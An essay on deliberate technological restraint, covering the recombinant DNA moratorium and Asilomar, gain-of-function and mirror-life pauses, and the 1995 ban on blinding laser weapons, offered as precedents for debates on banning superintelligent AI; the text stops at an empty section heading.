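# Lines of research that were deliberately given up: human cloning, human germline engineering and blinding laser weapons, and what they suggest for AI

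## What it means for science to give up a line of research

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that appears feasible. The usual examples are human cloning, germline engineering (making heritable changes to human genes) and blinding laser weapons. The argument is that researchers could have pursued all three and somebody stood to gain from each, but the world has largely gone without them because people decided not to pursue them. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay against building AI that outperforms people across the board, includes human cloning and germline engineering in a short list of technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing. Thierry (2026) cited cloning and blinding lasers as similar examples in a social media thread arguing that AI is not inevitable.

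Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). A common reply is that nobody can stop a technology with so much to offer. That reply is wrong as a general rule if people really did stop human cloning, germline engineering and blinding lasers, but these cases don't refute it if the technologies stalled for other reasons.

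Restraint here means giving up a line of research, which is narrower than regulating it. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book against building superintelligence, cites American controls on drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hair styling as proof that humanity can impede progress. The controls do show this, but the activities they regulate continue. Evidence that people can slow an activity is only weak evidence that they can give it up.

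### Where a technology can be stopped

A technology passes through roughly five stages: basic research, development into something that works, production, transfer to other parties, and use. People have called a halt at each stage.

A technology can be stopped or restricted at different stages, from basic research to transfer. Proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere have stalled at basic research. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned during development because of risk and cost, according to *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog article by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans production,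 as well as use, transfer and stockpiling, according to *Legal instruments*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). UNODA also lists a 1996 agreement on mines that prohibits the transfer of anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find.

Poison gas and germ weapons illustrate a halt at the stage of use, which can leave earlier stages untouched. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed using them, but developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring them were not prohibited until the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, according to *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons CCW*, a text from GICHD, a mine-clearance centre in Geneva. A government could therefore stockpile germ weapons for 47 years and poison gas for 68 without breaking the Protocol, as long as it didn't use them.

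Negotiators have practical reasons to restrict only the later stages. Outsiders can often see use more easily than research, which happens in laboratories. According to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, ten states wanted the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers to ban production as well. Four states objected that a production ban would need verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The chairman also thought it would require intrusive inspection, and the final text did not ban production. The earlier stages also tend to serve other purposes. Armies use lasers to measure range and mark targets, and embryo research that might lead to a cloned child might also lead to a treatment.

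Halting the use of a technology can slow the earlier stages of its development without forbidding them. Nuclear power stations at first became cheaper as engineers built more of them. AI Impacts argues that from about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small experiments in design, so builders learned more slowly and nuclear power never gained a cost advantage. The effect is weaker where developers can make progress without customers, as a government laboratory with a secure budget may be able to do.

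### The instruments

An agreement among scientists is usually the quickest way to stop a line of research. It needs no legislation, and the people who make it understand the experiments. But it has no legal force, and it restrains only those who care what their colleagues think.

Under a funding rule, a government or foundation declines to pay for a line of work. This can drive university researchers out of a field while leaving private investors and foreign governments free to carry on. Maas gives the example of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in the early 1990s closed a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more applied computing. DARPA's reasons may have had little to do with danger, and research on machine intelligence survived the closure.

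National law adds penalties, but they apply only within the country's borders. Italy's ban on nuclear power did not stop France from building reactors next door. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that developers can usually get round a local prohibition by moving, so the most dangerous kinds of AI development would call for agreement between states. That agreement would take the form of a treaty, which binds the states that join it and can take many years to negotiate.

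Stigma can deter research more strongly than any of the other instruments, even though nobody enacts it. AI Impacts gives the example of trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It supposes that if Pfizer had run one for covid in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, the company would have faced far worse than fines and might not have survived. Stigma can also weaken suddenly. Researchers treated artificially cooling the planet as almost unmentionable until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Two years later, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. AI Impacts thinks norms hold best when they support rules that somebody can enforce. When norms and rules work together, it is hard to tell afterwards which of them stopped the research.

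### Moratorium and ban

A moratorium is a halt meant to last until a set date or until a condition is met. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, and a preemptive ban is one that states or lawmakers agree on before the thing is in general use. In 1974, biologists wrote a public letter about moving genes between species and asked for a moratorium on certain experiments. As Rogers points out in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, the 2023 open letter on pausing large AI experiments also asked for a moratorium. Aguirre's essay of the same year goes further and calls for an indefinite limit on the computing power used to train any one AI system. That is a ban by the definitions here, although he leaves room for humanity to reopen the question deliberately.

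People who cite precedents often confuse pausing a line of research with giving it up permanently. A moratorium that ended when its conditions were met achieved its purpose, and it is evidence that researchers can wait. But it is little evidence of whether they can give something up for good.

### Three questions for any claimed case

Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. Maas includes this among his cases of remarkable delay, and nobody had forbidden the device or, as far as anyone knows, decided against it. The absence of a technology is therefore poor evidence of restraint by itself. Three questions help to sort the cases:

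- Could it have been done?
- Did anyone with the means to do it want it?
- Did the decision stop it, or would cost, failure or a substitute have stopped it anyway?

Feasibility is hard to judge because a successful halt also stops the work that would have shown whether the research was feasible. Opponents of experiments in cooling the planet object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but AI Impacts notes that this is partly because opponents have stopped the experiments. Maas warns of a hindsight bias in the same direction, in which people tend to assume that a project a government dropped would never have worked and that the government knew this. Some abandoned projects were hopeless, but anyone who assumes that all of them were cannot count any of them as restraint.

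Demand has to be judged for particular actors, because a technology may be worth a great deal to the world and very little to anyone in a position to build it. The definition used by AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects case studies, requires that some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. This is hard to judge even in the project's own cases. Faster covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by delivering them two months sooner. The 2023 essay calls this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The best evidence of demand is probably that someone spent money on the technology, whether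 by building a prototype, placing an order or buying the product.

Most of the disagreement is about why research was given up. Maas finds that governments and firms dropped technologies because they looked unworkable, cost too much or duplicated something already available, and also because of political instability and bureaucratic quarrels. He credits genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". But high costs can themselves result from political decisions. AI Impacts estimates that American safety oversight made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, so a utility that gave up on reactors because of the expense was partly responding to a political choice. Imagined rules have also held back technology. For centuries hardly anyone in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because inventors and investors wrongly believed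 that Parliament had outlawed them.

Nobody can rerun history without the prohibition, so whether it caused the research to stop will always be a matter of judgement. That judgement is stronger when people were already developing the technology when the prohibition came and stopped soon afterwards.

### Germline and somatic cells

Two of the three cases, human cloning and germline engineering, involve the distinction between germline and somatic cells. The germline consists of eggs, sperm and early embryos, and descendants can inherit genetic changes made there. Somatic cells are all the other cells of the body, such as skin, liver or blood cells, and changes to them are not inherited. A doctor who edits a patient's blood-forming cells to treat sickle-cell disease alters only that patient, who has consented. The same edit in a newly fertilised egg would reach nearly every cell of the future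 child, including the cells that later make eggs or sperm, so later generations who had no say in the edit might inherit it.

Heritable genome editing means editing the genes of an egg, sperm or embryo that someone then uses to start a pregnancy. A scientist who edits an embryo but never transfers it to a womb has changed germline cells, but no child inherits the change. A law can therefore forbid the pregnancy while permitting the laboratory work.

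Cloning can be divided in a similar way. In nuclear transfer, a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, so the resulting embryo has almost exactly the same genes as the cell's donor. Reproductive cloning uses this technique to produce a child, while research cloning uses it to make embryos for study or as a source of cells. Because the first steps are identical, the two are harder to tell apart by inspecting the work than by knowing its purpose.

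### A framework treaty and the rule of consensus

The ban on blinding lasers is in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. The convention is a framework that sets out how states join, amend and add to the agreement, while separate protocols contain the rules about weapons. A United Nations conference adopted the convention on 10 October 1980, and it took effect on 2 December 1983. The UN's treaty register lists 128 parties to it under its full title, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*.

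Doswald-Beck writes that negotiators discussed many weapons in the preparatory talks for the CCW but adopted only three protocols in 1980. These covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains that a state that joins must accept at least two protocols. Any party may propose a new one. Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons, was adopted on 13 October 1995 and entered into force on 30 July 1998. The UN record of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties, so some members of the CCW have never accepted it.

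The CCW's members decide by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe as the absence of any formal objection. This is not the same as unanimity. A delegation that dislikes a text can record its reservations, let the text pass and later decline to join the treaty, but a single formal objection can block the text for everyone. Ebo and Prizeman observe that the rule has kept militarily powerful states in the negotiations and has made progress difficult. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions got their treaties outside the CCW, and the 1997 Oslo conference on landmines allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus proved impossible. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, counts Protocol IV as the only ban on an inhumane category of weapon in the CCW's first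 forty years.

A ban passes under this rule only if no participating power objects strongly enough to block it. The powers are therefore more likely to keep to the ban, but it may also be that none of them wanted the weapon very much.

### The three cases

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck recalls that most governments thought blinding laser weapons were science fiction. By the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that mentioned injuring an enemy's eyes. The US Army was due to receive another laser, mounted on a rifle. Its stated targets were optical devices, but it could blind a person a kilometre away. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), adopted that October, forbids states to use lasers specifically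 designed to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone.

Human reproductive cloning became a practical question with Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult body cell. She was born in Scotland on 5 July 1996, and the scientists who cloned her announced her birth in February 1997. Many governments later outlawed reproductive cloning in humans, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A long effort to agree on a worldwide treaty ended in 2005 with a non-binding UN declaration.

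People debated human germline engineering for decades before biologists had a precise tool for it, the gene-editing method CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and the argument over a moratorium or a ban has continued since. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list last updated in October 2023, includes the genetic engineering of humans among its plausible cases, which the group says it had not investigated.

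## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75 and the scientists' pauses that followed it

Biologists halted some of their own research before governments had to decide about cloned children, edited embryos or blinding lasers. In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and their colleagues complied. Seven months later, a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, replaced the halt with safety rules. "Asilomar" has since become shorthand for scientists restraining themselves.

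### Gene splicing and the feared hazard

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) describes a typical experiment. The scientist starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, separately from the main chromosome. An enzyme cuts the loop and leaves "sticky" ends. The scientist then cuts another organism's DNA into fragments with matching ends, mixes these fragments with the opened loops and uses a second enzyme to seal the joins. The enlarged loop goes back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides. A single fragment of frog DNA can become millions of identical copies, and a bacterium with the right human gene can make insulin.

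The worry arose because most laboratories used *E. coli*, the bacterium biologists knew best, and strains of it also live in the human gut and swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. If a laboratory worker swallowed a bacterium carrying a toxin gene, an antibiotic-resistance gene or part of a tumour virus, the new gene might spread to other bacteria and other people. Nobody had seen this happen, but an escaped organism, unlike a chemical spill, can multiply. Before the Asilomar meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner warned that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb's 2025 report on the meeting's fiftieth anniversary).

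### From one cancelled experiment to a moratorium

Before the 1974 pause, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up an experiment of his own. In 1971 he was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared that it might cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg that June to object. Berg dismissed his worries, but then talked with friends and colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

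Berg's decision not to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria applied only to his own laboratory. Two years later, other scientists were requesting plasmids so that they could do the experiment themselves. "I was really shocked," he told Time, in *Doomsday*.

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. At a conference on nucleic acids that June, most participants voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote to the Academy's president that scientists might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines "should that seem necessary". The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974.

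The group published its answer in *Science* on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it, including combinations of resistance unknown in nature;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

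They asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The halt was a moratorium, to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would suffer.

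The letter left much of the field free to continue, so the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* is too broad in describing the pause as a moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Its report that scientists observed the halt universally is better supported and matches Berg's recollection in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004). Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, adds "as far as it is possible to know", a sensible qualification because the letter provided for no inspections.

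The recombinant DNA pause is a strong, though small, case of restraint. The experiments were feasible and laboratories were preparing to do them. High costs, failed experiments or the availability of a substitute can hardly explain why so many scientists stopped in the same summer.

### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that three working groups had prepared for the meeting, one each on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of more complex organisms. The programme of the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) opened with methods for joining DNA, followed by the ecology of plasmids and gut bacteria.

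The participants disagreed sharply. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now thought everyone should get on with their experiments. When others discussed the dangers to laboratory workers, he heckled that nobody could measure them. Cobb writes that most participants saw a choice between reform and the status quo, and settled on reform because they feared harsher rules from the federal government.

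The organisers' four-page *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported agreement that most of the work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the minimal level, scientists needed little more than lab coats, prompt disinfection and a rule against eating at the bench. At the high level, they needed airlocks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and a shower before leaving.

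The participants realised that they could add to physical barriers such as walls and airlocks by breeding bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. It also gave the two sides something to agree on, since biologists who thought an experiment dangerous could accept it if it used the weakened bacteria, and those who thought it harmless could go ahead once the bacteria were ready.

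A few experiments stayed off limits for the time being: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Scientists could now join animal-virus DNA to plasmids in a moderate-risk laboratory, which the 1974 letter had asked everyone to defer. For most purposes, then, the moratorium had ended after seven months.

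The NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, released on 23 June 1976. According to the NIH's announcement (1976), they set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar scheme would have. The guidelines governed the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply. Because the scientists' agreement was now a condition of funding, a laboratory that ignored it risked losing money as well as the respect of other scientists.

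### One experiment through the grading

The 1976 guidelines gave each permitted experiment with *E. coli* two grades. The physical grade ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the sealed facilities that scientists use for the deadliest germs. The biological grade ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which doesn't usually settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a version weakened so that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, scientists also had to confirm the weakness in animal tests.

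The riskiest permitted work was the "shotgun" experiment, in which a scientist chops up all of an organism's DNA and puts the unsorted fragments into bacteria. Singer lists the requirements by the source of the DNA, and these are some of them:

| Source of the DNA | Physical grade | Biological grade |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, or EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals | P3 | EK2 |
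| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants not known to be harmful | P2 | EK1 |

The committee ranked the sources largely by how likely their DNA was to contain an undetected hazard to people. Primate tissue might carry viruses that infect humans, and primate genes might work in the human body.

A biologist who wanted to study one chicken gene might begin with a shotgun experiment, which involved thousands of unknown DNA fragments. A virus might be hidden among them, so the work required P3 and EK2 containment. P3 meant a laboratory with safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rest of the building, and EK2 meant a weakened bacterial strain that the NIH had certified.

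The biologist could lower the requirement by learning more about the DNA. If the wanted gene made up at least 99% of the sample by weight before the biologist joined it to a plasmid, and there was evidence that the sample held no harmful genes, the requirement dropped one step, to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. For a colony grown from the original shotgun experiment, it could drop further, to P2 with EK1, once the biologist had examined the colony rigorously and shown it to be free of harmful genes.

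The guidelines permitted some experiments that few laboratories could carry out. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so shotgun work on primate DNA could go ahead only in the few P4 facilities. The guidelines also deferred six kinds of experiment outright, including any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA.

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes how the NIH soon relaxed its rules. By 1978 the original guidelines seemed unnecessarily restrictive, and that December the NIH issued a revised version with a procedure for further changes. It lowered the physical containment requirements for some K-12 experiments in January 1980, relaxed containment again that November, and exempted research with K-12 altogether in July 1981. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain,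 so five years after the guidelines appeared, they no longer covered most of the field, including the chicken experiment.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, joined a colleague in proposing to go further and turn the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH money and to require advance review of certain experiments.

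The record since then suggests that the early fears were excessive. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Strict containment can't account for much of that record, since most of those experiments presumably came after the 1981 exemption. That doesn't mean the moratorium was a mistake, because nobody had this evidence in 1974 and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for time to think. But biologists gave up very little permanently. They resumed most of the work in 1975, relying on containment because they didn't yet know how dangerous it was, and the NIH loosened the rules later as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

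### Human genetic modification was not on the agenda

Asilomar did not stop the genetic modification of humans, although some writers on AI credit it with doing so. The list of deferred experiments in the summary statement covers dangerous microbes, toxins and large volumes of culture, and contains no restriction on changing the genes of a person, an embryo, an egg or a sperm.

Sundaram names gene therapy and biological warfare as two obvious subjects missing from the programme, and cites the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the organisers had defined the matter as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Berg, one of the organisers, agreed in 2004 that the meeting had not confronted gene therapy in either somatic or germline cells. He defended the omission on the grounds that those possibilities "were still far in the future", the participants had three days, and the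 experiments that worried them were about to happen.

*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt 2025) traces public debate about redesigning humans back to the late 1950s. In 1957 the geneticist Hermann Muller told a New York audience that people would one day make genetic copies of admired individuals by moving a cell nucleus into a human egg. When Berg presented his planned experiments at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the students argued until midnight about human engineering and the memory of Hitler. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, according to an account quoted by Cobb. Brandt concludes that Asilomar narrowed this older, wider debate to laboratory safety.

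American policy on human genes came later and did not come from the 1975 meeting. *Governing with public engagement* recounts how a presidential commission's 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, drew the boundaries between somatic and germline changes and between medical and non-medical uses. The 1975 meeting played at most an indirect part in holding back heritable changes in humans, through the advisory committees and the habit of public review that grew out of it.

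### Public trust and who got to decide

The popular account is that scientists saw a danger, stopped, and earned the public's trust. A short history posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American bioethics group, says the moratorium was unprecedented, "but it worked". *Asilomar*, a set of lecture slides by Baltimore (2017), calls the meeting a landmark in scientists' social responsibility. But Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, identified two rival memories of 1975, one of a needless disruption of good science and the other of an elitist gathering that shut people out.

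In his defence, Berg thinks people believed the scientists who drew attention to the risk because those scientists had the most to lose from a halt. More than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who reported the quarrels as well as the conclusions. Action also came quickly, before an entrenched opposition could form, and Congress passed no restrictive law. Members introduced several bills in 1977, and some proposals included a total moratorium until the risks had been assessed. None of the bills reached the floor in that Congress, according to Johnson, although several states and local governments adopted their own rules.

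In *Asilomar déjà vu?*, Stevens and Newman (2025), long-standing critics of the biotechnology industry, contend that the scientists acted to prevent a federal law. They quote Baltimore telling an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to constrain researchers too much. Berg comes close to conceding this when he writes that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others.

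The wish to keep Congress out doesn't show that the worry was insincere, since Berg had given up his own SV40 experiment in 1971, well before any of these bills. The scientists' sincerity is harder to defend where money is concerned. Cobb reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly taken out a patent on a key gene-splicing technique. Cobb thinks the whole effort would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme if the news had come out in time.

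In *Taking responsibility*, an article in *Science* for the anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) is concerned more with the precedent Asilomar set than with the motives of 1975. He thinks its approach to self-regulation, in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return, matters more to its legacy than its particular rules. He grants that this approach may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but argues that in the long run it has bred "reactive distrust". In an editorial in the same journal, summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy similarly suggests that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to take the public's concerns around the world seriously.

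Berg offers no measure of the trust he says scientists gained, but distrust of science fifty years later could have many causes besides one meeting. The best evidence for Hurlbut's side may come from West Germany, where Brandt finds the argument over gene technology became far more heated in the 1980s than in America, Britain or France. Molecular biologists there complained that the public was confusing gene splicing in bacteria with cloning and embryo research. Limiting the discussion to laboratory safety had suited the scientists, but much of the German public never accepted that limit.

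The two sides disagree less about whether anyone could repeat the exercise. Berg himself doubted that an Asilomar-style meeting would work for stem cells, germline gene therapy or engineered crops, because economic interests and deep moral disagreements were already involved. The participants in 1975 all wanted the science to continue and argued only about how. That common ground is missing when some parties want the research never to happen.

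The neglect of biological weapons shows another weakness of an agreement among colleagues. Most people at Asilomar assumed that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had dealt with them. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. As late as June 1982, the NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, reasoning that the convention already covered it.

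### Gain-of-function research and mirror life

In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), the law professor Hank Greely defines an "Asilomar" as a call by scientists for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. He distinguishes this from a pause that a government imposes. He finds few cases that fully qualify. He considers scientists' near-universal rejection of reproductive cloning only a "partial Asilomar", because they issued no formal call and held no meeting, and he considers the 2015 call for a moratorium on human germline editing too recent to judge. With so few examples, he declines to draw any conclusion about how well the method works.

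Greely's example of a government pause is the one on gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous, such as the ability to spread more easily. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it reviewed the risks. Experts and the public had already argued about the work at length, but Greely stresses that the virologists did not impose the halt themselves. It ended in December 2017, when the NIH said it would again consider funding the experiments under a new review system. Like the 1974 pause, it ended with the research allowed under conditions.

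That settlement didn't hold. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China. It also required officials to suspend federally funded work of this kind in the United States until they had a new policy, which they were given 120 days to write. In 1976 scientists had helped to design the rules for their own work on recombinant DNA, and the argument over it faded as the evidence came in. Evidence has not calmed the dispute over gain-of-function research in the same way, partly because people still disagree about whether such work caused the covid pandemic.

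Mirror life is closer to the 1974 pattern. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024 dozens of scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned of this in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This too is a proposed moratorium, because it includes a condition for lifting the ban.

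Two months later, 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with mirror life on the programme. They published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the backing of only a tenth of the participants, but issued no joint decision. Cobb summarises the position on mirror life as a rejection of the idea that it is inevitable. Stevens and Newman had complained beforehand that the organisers, in their materials, gave more thought to how mirror-life research might proceed than to whether it should. They also asked why a technology beyond present methods was getting such urgent attention when gain-of-function research was getting so little. The organisers had put gain-of-function work forward as a topic, but the participants hardly discussed it.

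Cobb argues that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. He may well be right about the timing, but scientists also give up little by holding back early. No one working on mirror bacteria has yet faced the choice that Berg's colleagues faced in 1974, when the plasmids were available and the experiments were ready to run.

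The 2025 entreaties also differ in wording from the scientists' 1975 promise. In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis of the entreaties in *Trends in Biotechnology*, sorting them into six themes, including regulation, data and release into the environment. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a commentary on their analysis, points out that the scientists of 1975 had made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could take over and enforce. Those who endorsed the entreaties in 2025 were making requests of others and did not commit themselves to stop anything, so regulators have no promise to turn into a rule.

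## How blinding laser weapons came to be banned, 1973–1995

Armies and arms companies were developing laser weapons largely in secret. Unlike the biologists who halted their own experiments in 1974, they came under pressure to stop from outsiders, first Sweden, then the Red Cross and finally Human Rights Watch. Few governments took much interest for most of two decades. Then, between January and September 1995, the United States went from opposing a ban to supporting one.

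### How a laser destroys sight

The cornea and lens focus a laser beam to almost a single point on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because the beam's rays are nearly parallel, like light from a distant star. A lamp sends out light in every direction, and its image covers a patch of the retina. In the dark, the pupil can be 7 millimetres wide. If the laser's spot on the retina is 20 micrometres (0.02 millimetres) wide, the pupil is 350 times as wide as the spot and has 350 × 350 = 122,500 times its area. Ignoring the light that the eye itself absorbs, the beam is then about 120,000 times as intense on the retina as at the pupil. In daylight, with a 3-millimetre pupil and the same spot, it is still 22,500 times as intense.

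This happens only at wavelengths that pass through the front of the eye. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report for delegates to that year's treaty conference, gives the dangerous range as roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres, which covers visible light and the near infrared. The eye focuses a near-infrared beam even though people can't see it. Lasers outside that range mostly injure the cornea, which is extremely painful but less likely to blind.

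Because the eye concentrates the light that enters it, a laser weapon the size of a rifle can blind people from far away. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wrote in its campaign paper *Blinding laser weapons* that the beam would be at least 50 centimetres wide at a distance of one kilometre. Only about one part in 5,000 of the light in a 50-centimetre beam would enter a 7-millimetre pupil, but the eye would focus that light onto a tiny spot on the retina. A beam that wide would also be easy to sweep across a group of people. Anyone looking through binoculars would be in more danger, because binoculars collect light over a larger area and send it into the eye.

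The heat kills the part of the retina it reaches. A very short pulse also causes a shockwave that bursts blood vessels, so that blood collects under the retina or leaks into the jelly in front of it. Damage to the centre of the retina is the most disabling, since people need that small area to read, drive or aim a rifle. A burn near the edge may matter little unless the bleeding spreads. Human Rights Watch describes a 19-year-old German civilian who was watching an American tank on manoeuvres at dusk from about 25 metres away. He saw a bright red flash and immediately lost some sight in both eyes. His doctors found bleeding in the retina and a hole in his field of vision, and concluded from his case and others like it that no medical treatment worked.

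Surgeons can replace a clouded lens or a damaged cornea, but the retina is nerve tissue, and its light-detecting cells don't grow back once they die. Experts cited by Human Rights Watch found that damage to even the outer parts of these cells alone starts a slow decline that no treatment can stop. The ICRC says surgery may help when the laser has harmed only the edges of the retina, but a specialist must operate within about 48 hours in a sterile theatre, and few battlefields have one nearby.

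Prevention is hardly easier. A laser pulse can blind in a millionth of a second, too fast for a blink, which takes about a quarter of a second, to protect the eye. Goggles can block a wavelength their makers know in advance, but a weapon can fire several wavelengths at once or switch rapidly between them. Goggles that blocked every wavelength a weapon might use would leave the wearer unable to see.

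The same physics applies to lasers not built as weapons. Armies had used laser rangefinders since the 1960s, and the most common type worked at 1,064 nanometres, well inside the range of wavelengths dangerous to the eye. Human Rights Watch conceded that no technical test could reliably separate a laser weapon from a rangefinder or a target designator, which marks a target for a guided bomb. The difference lay in the user's intent, and much of the later argument was about that intent.

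### Sweden's early proposals

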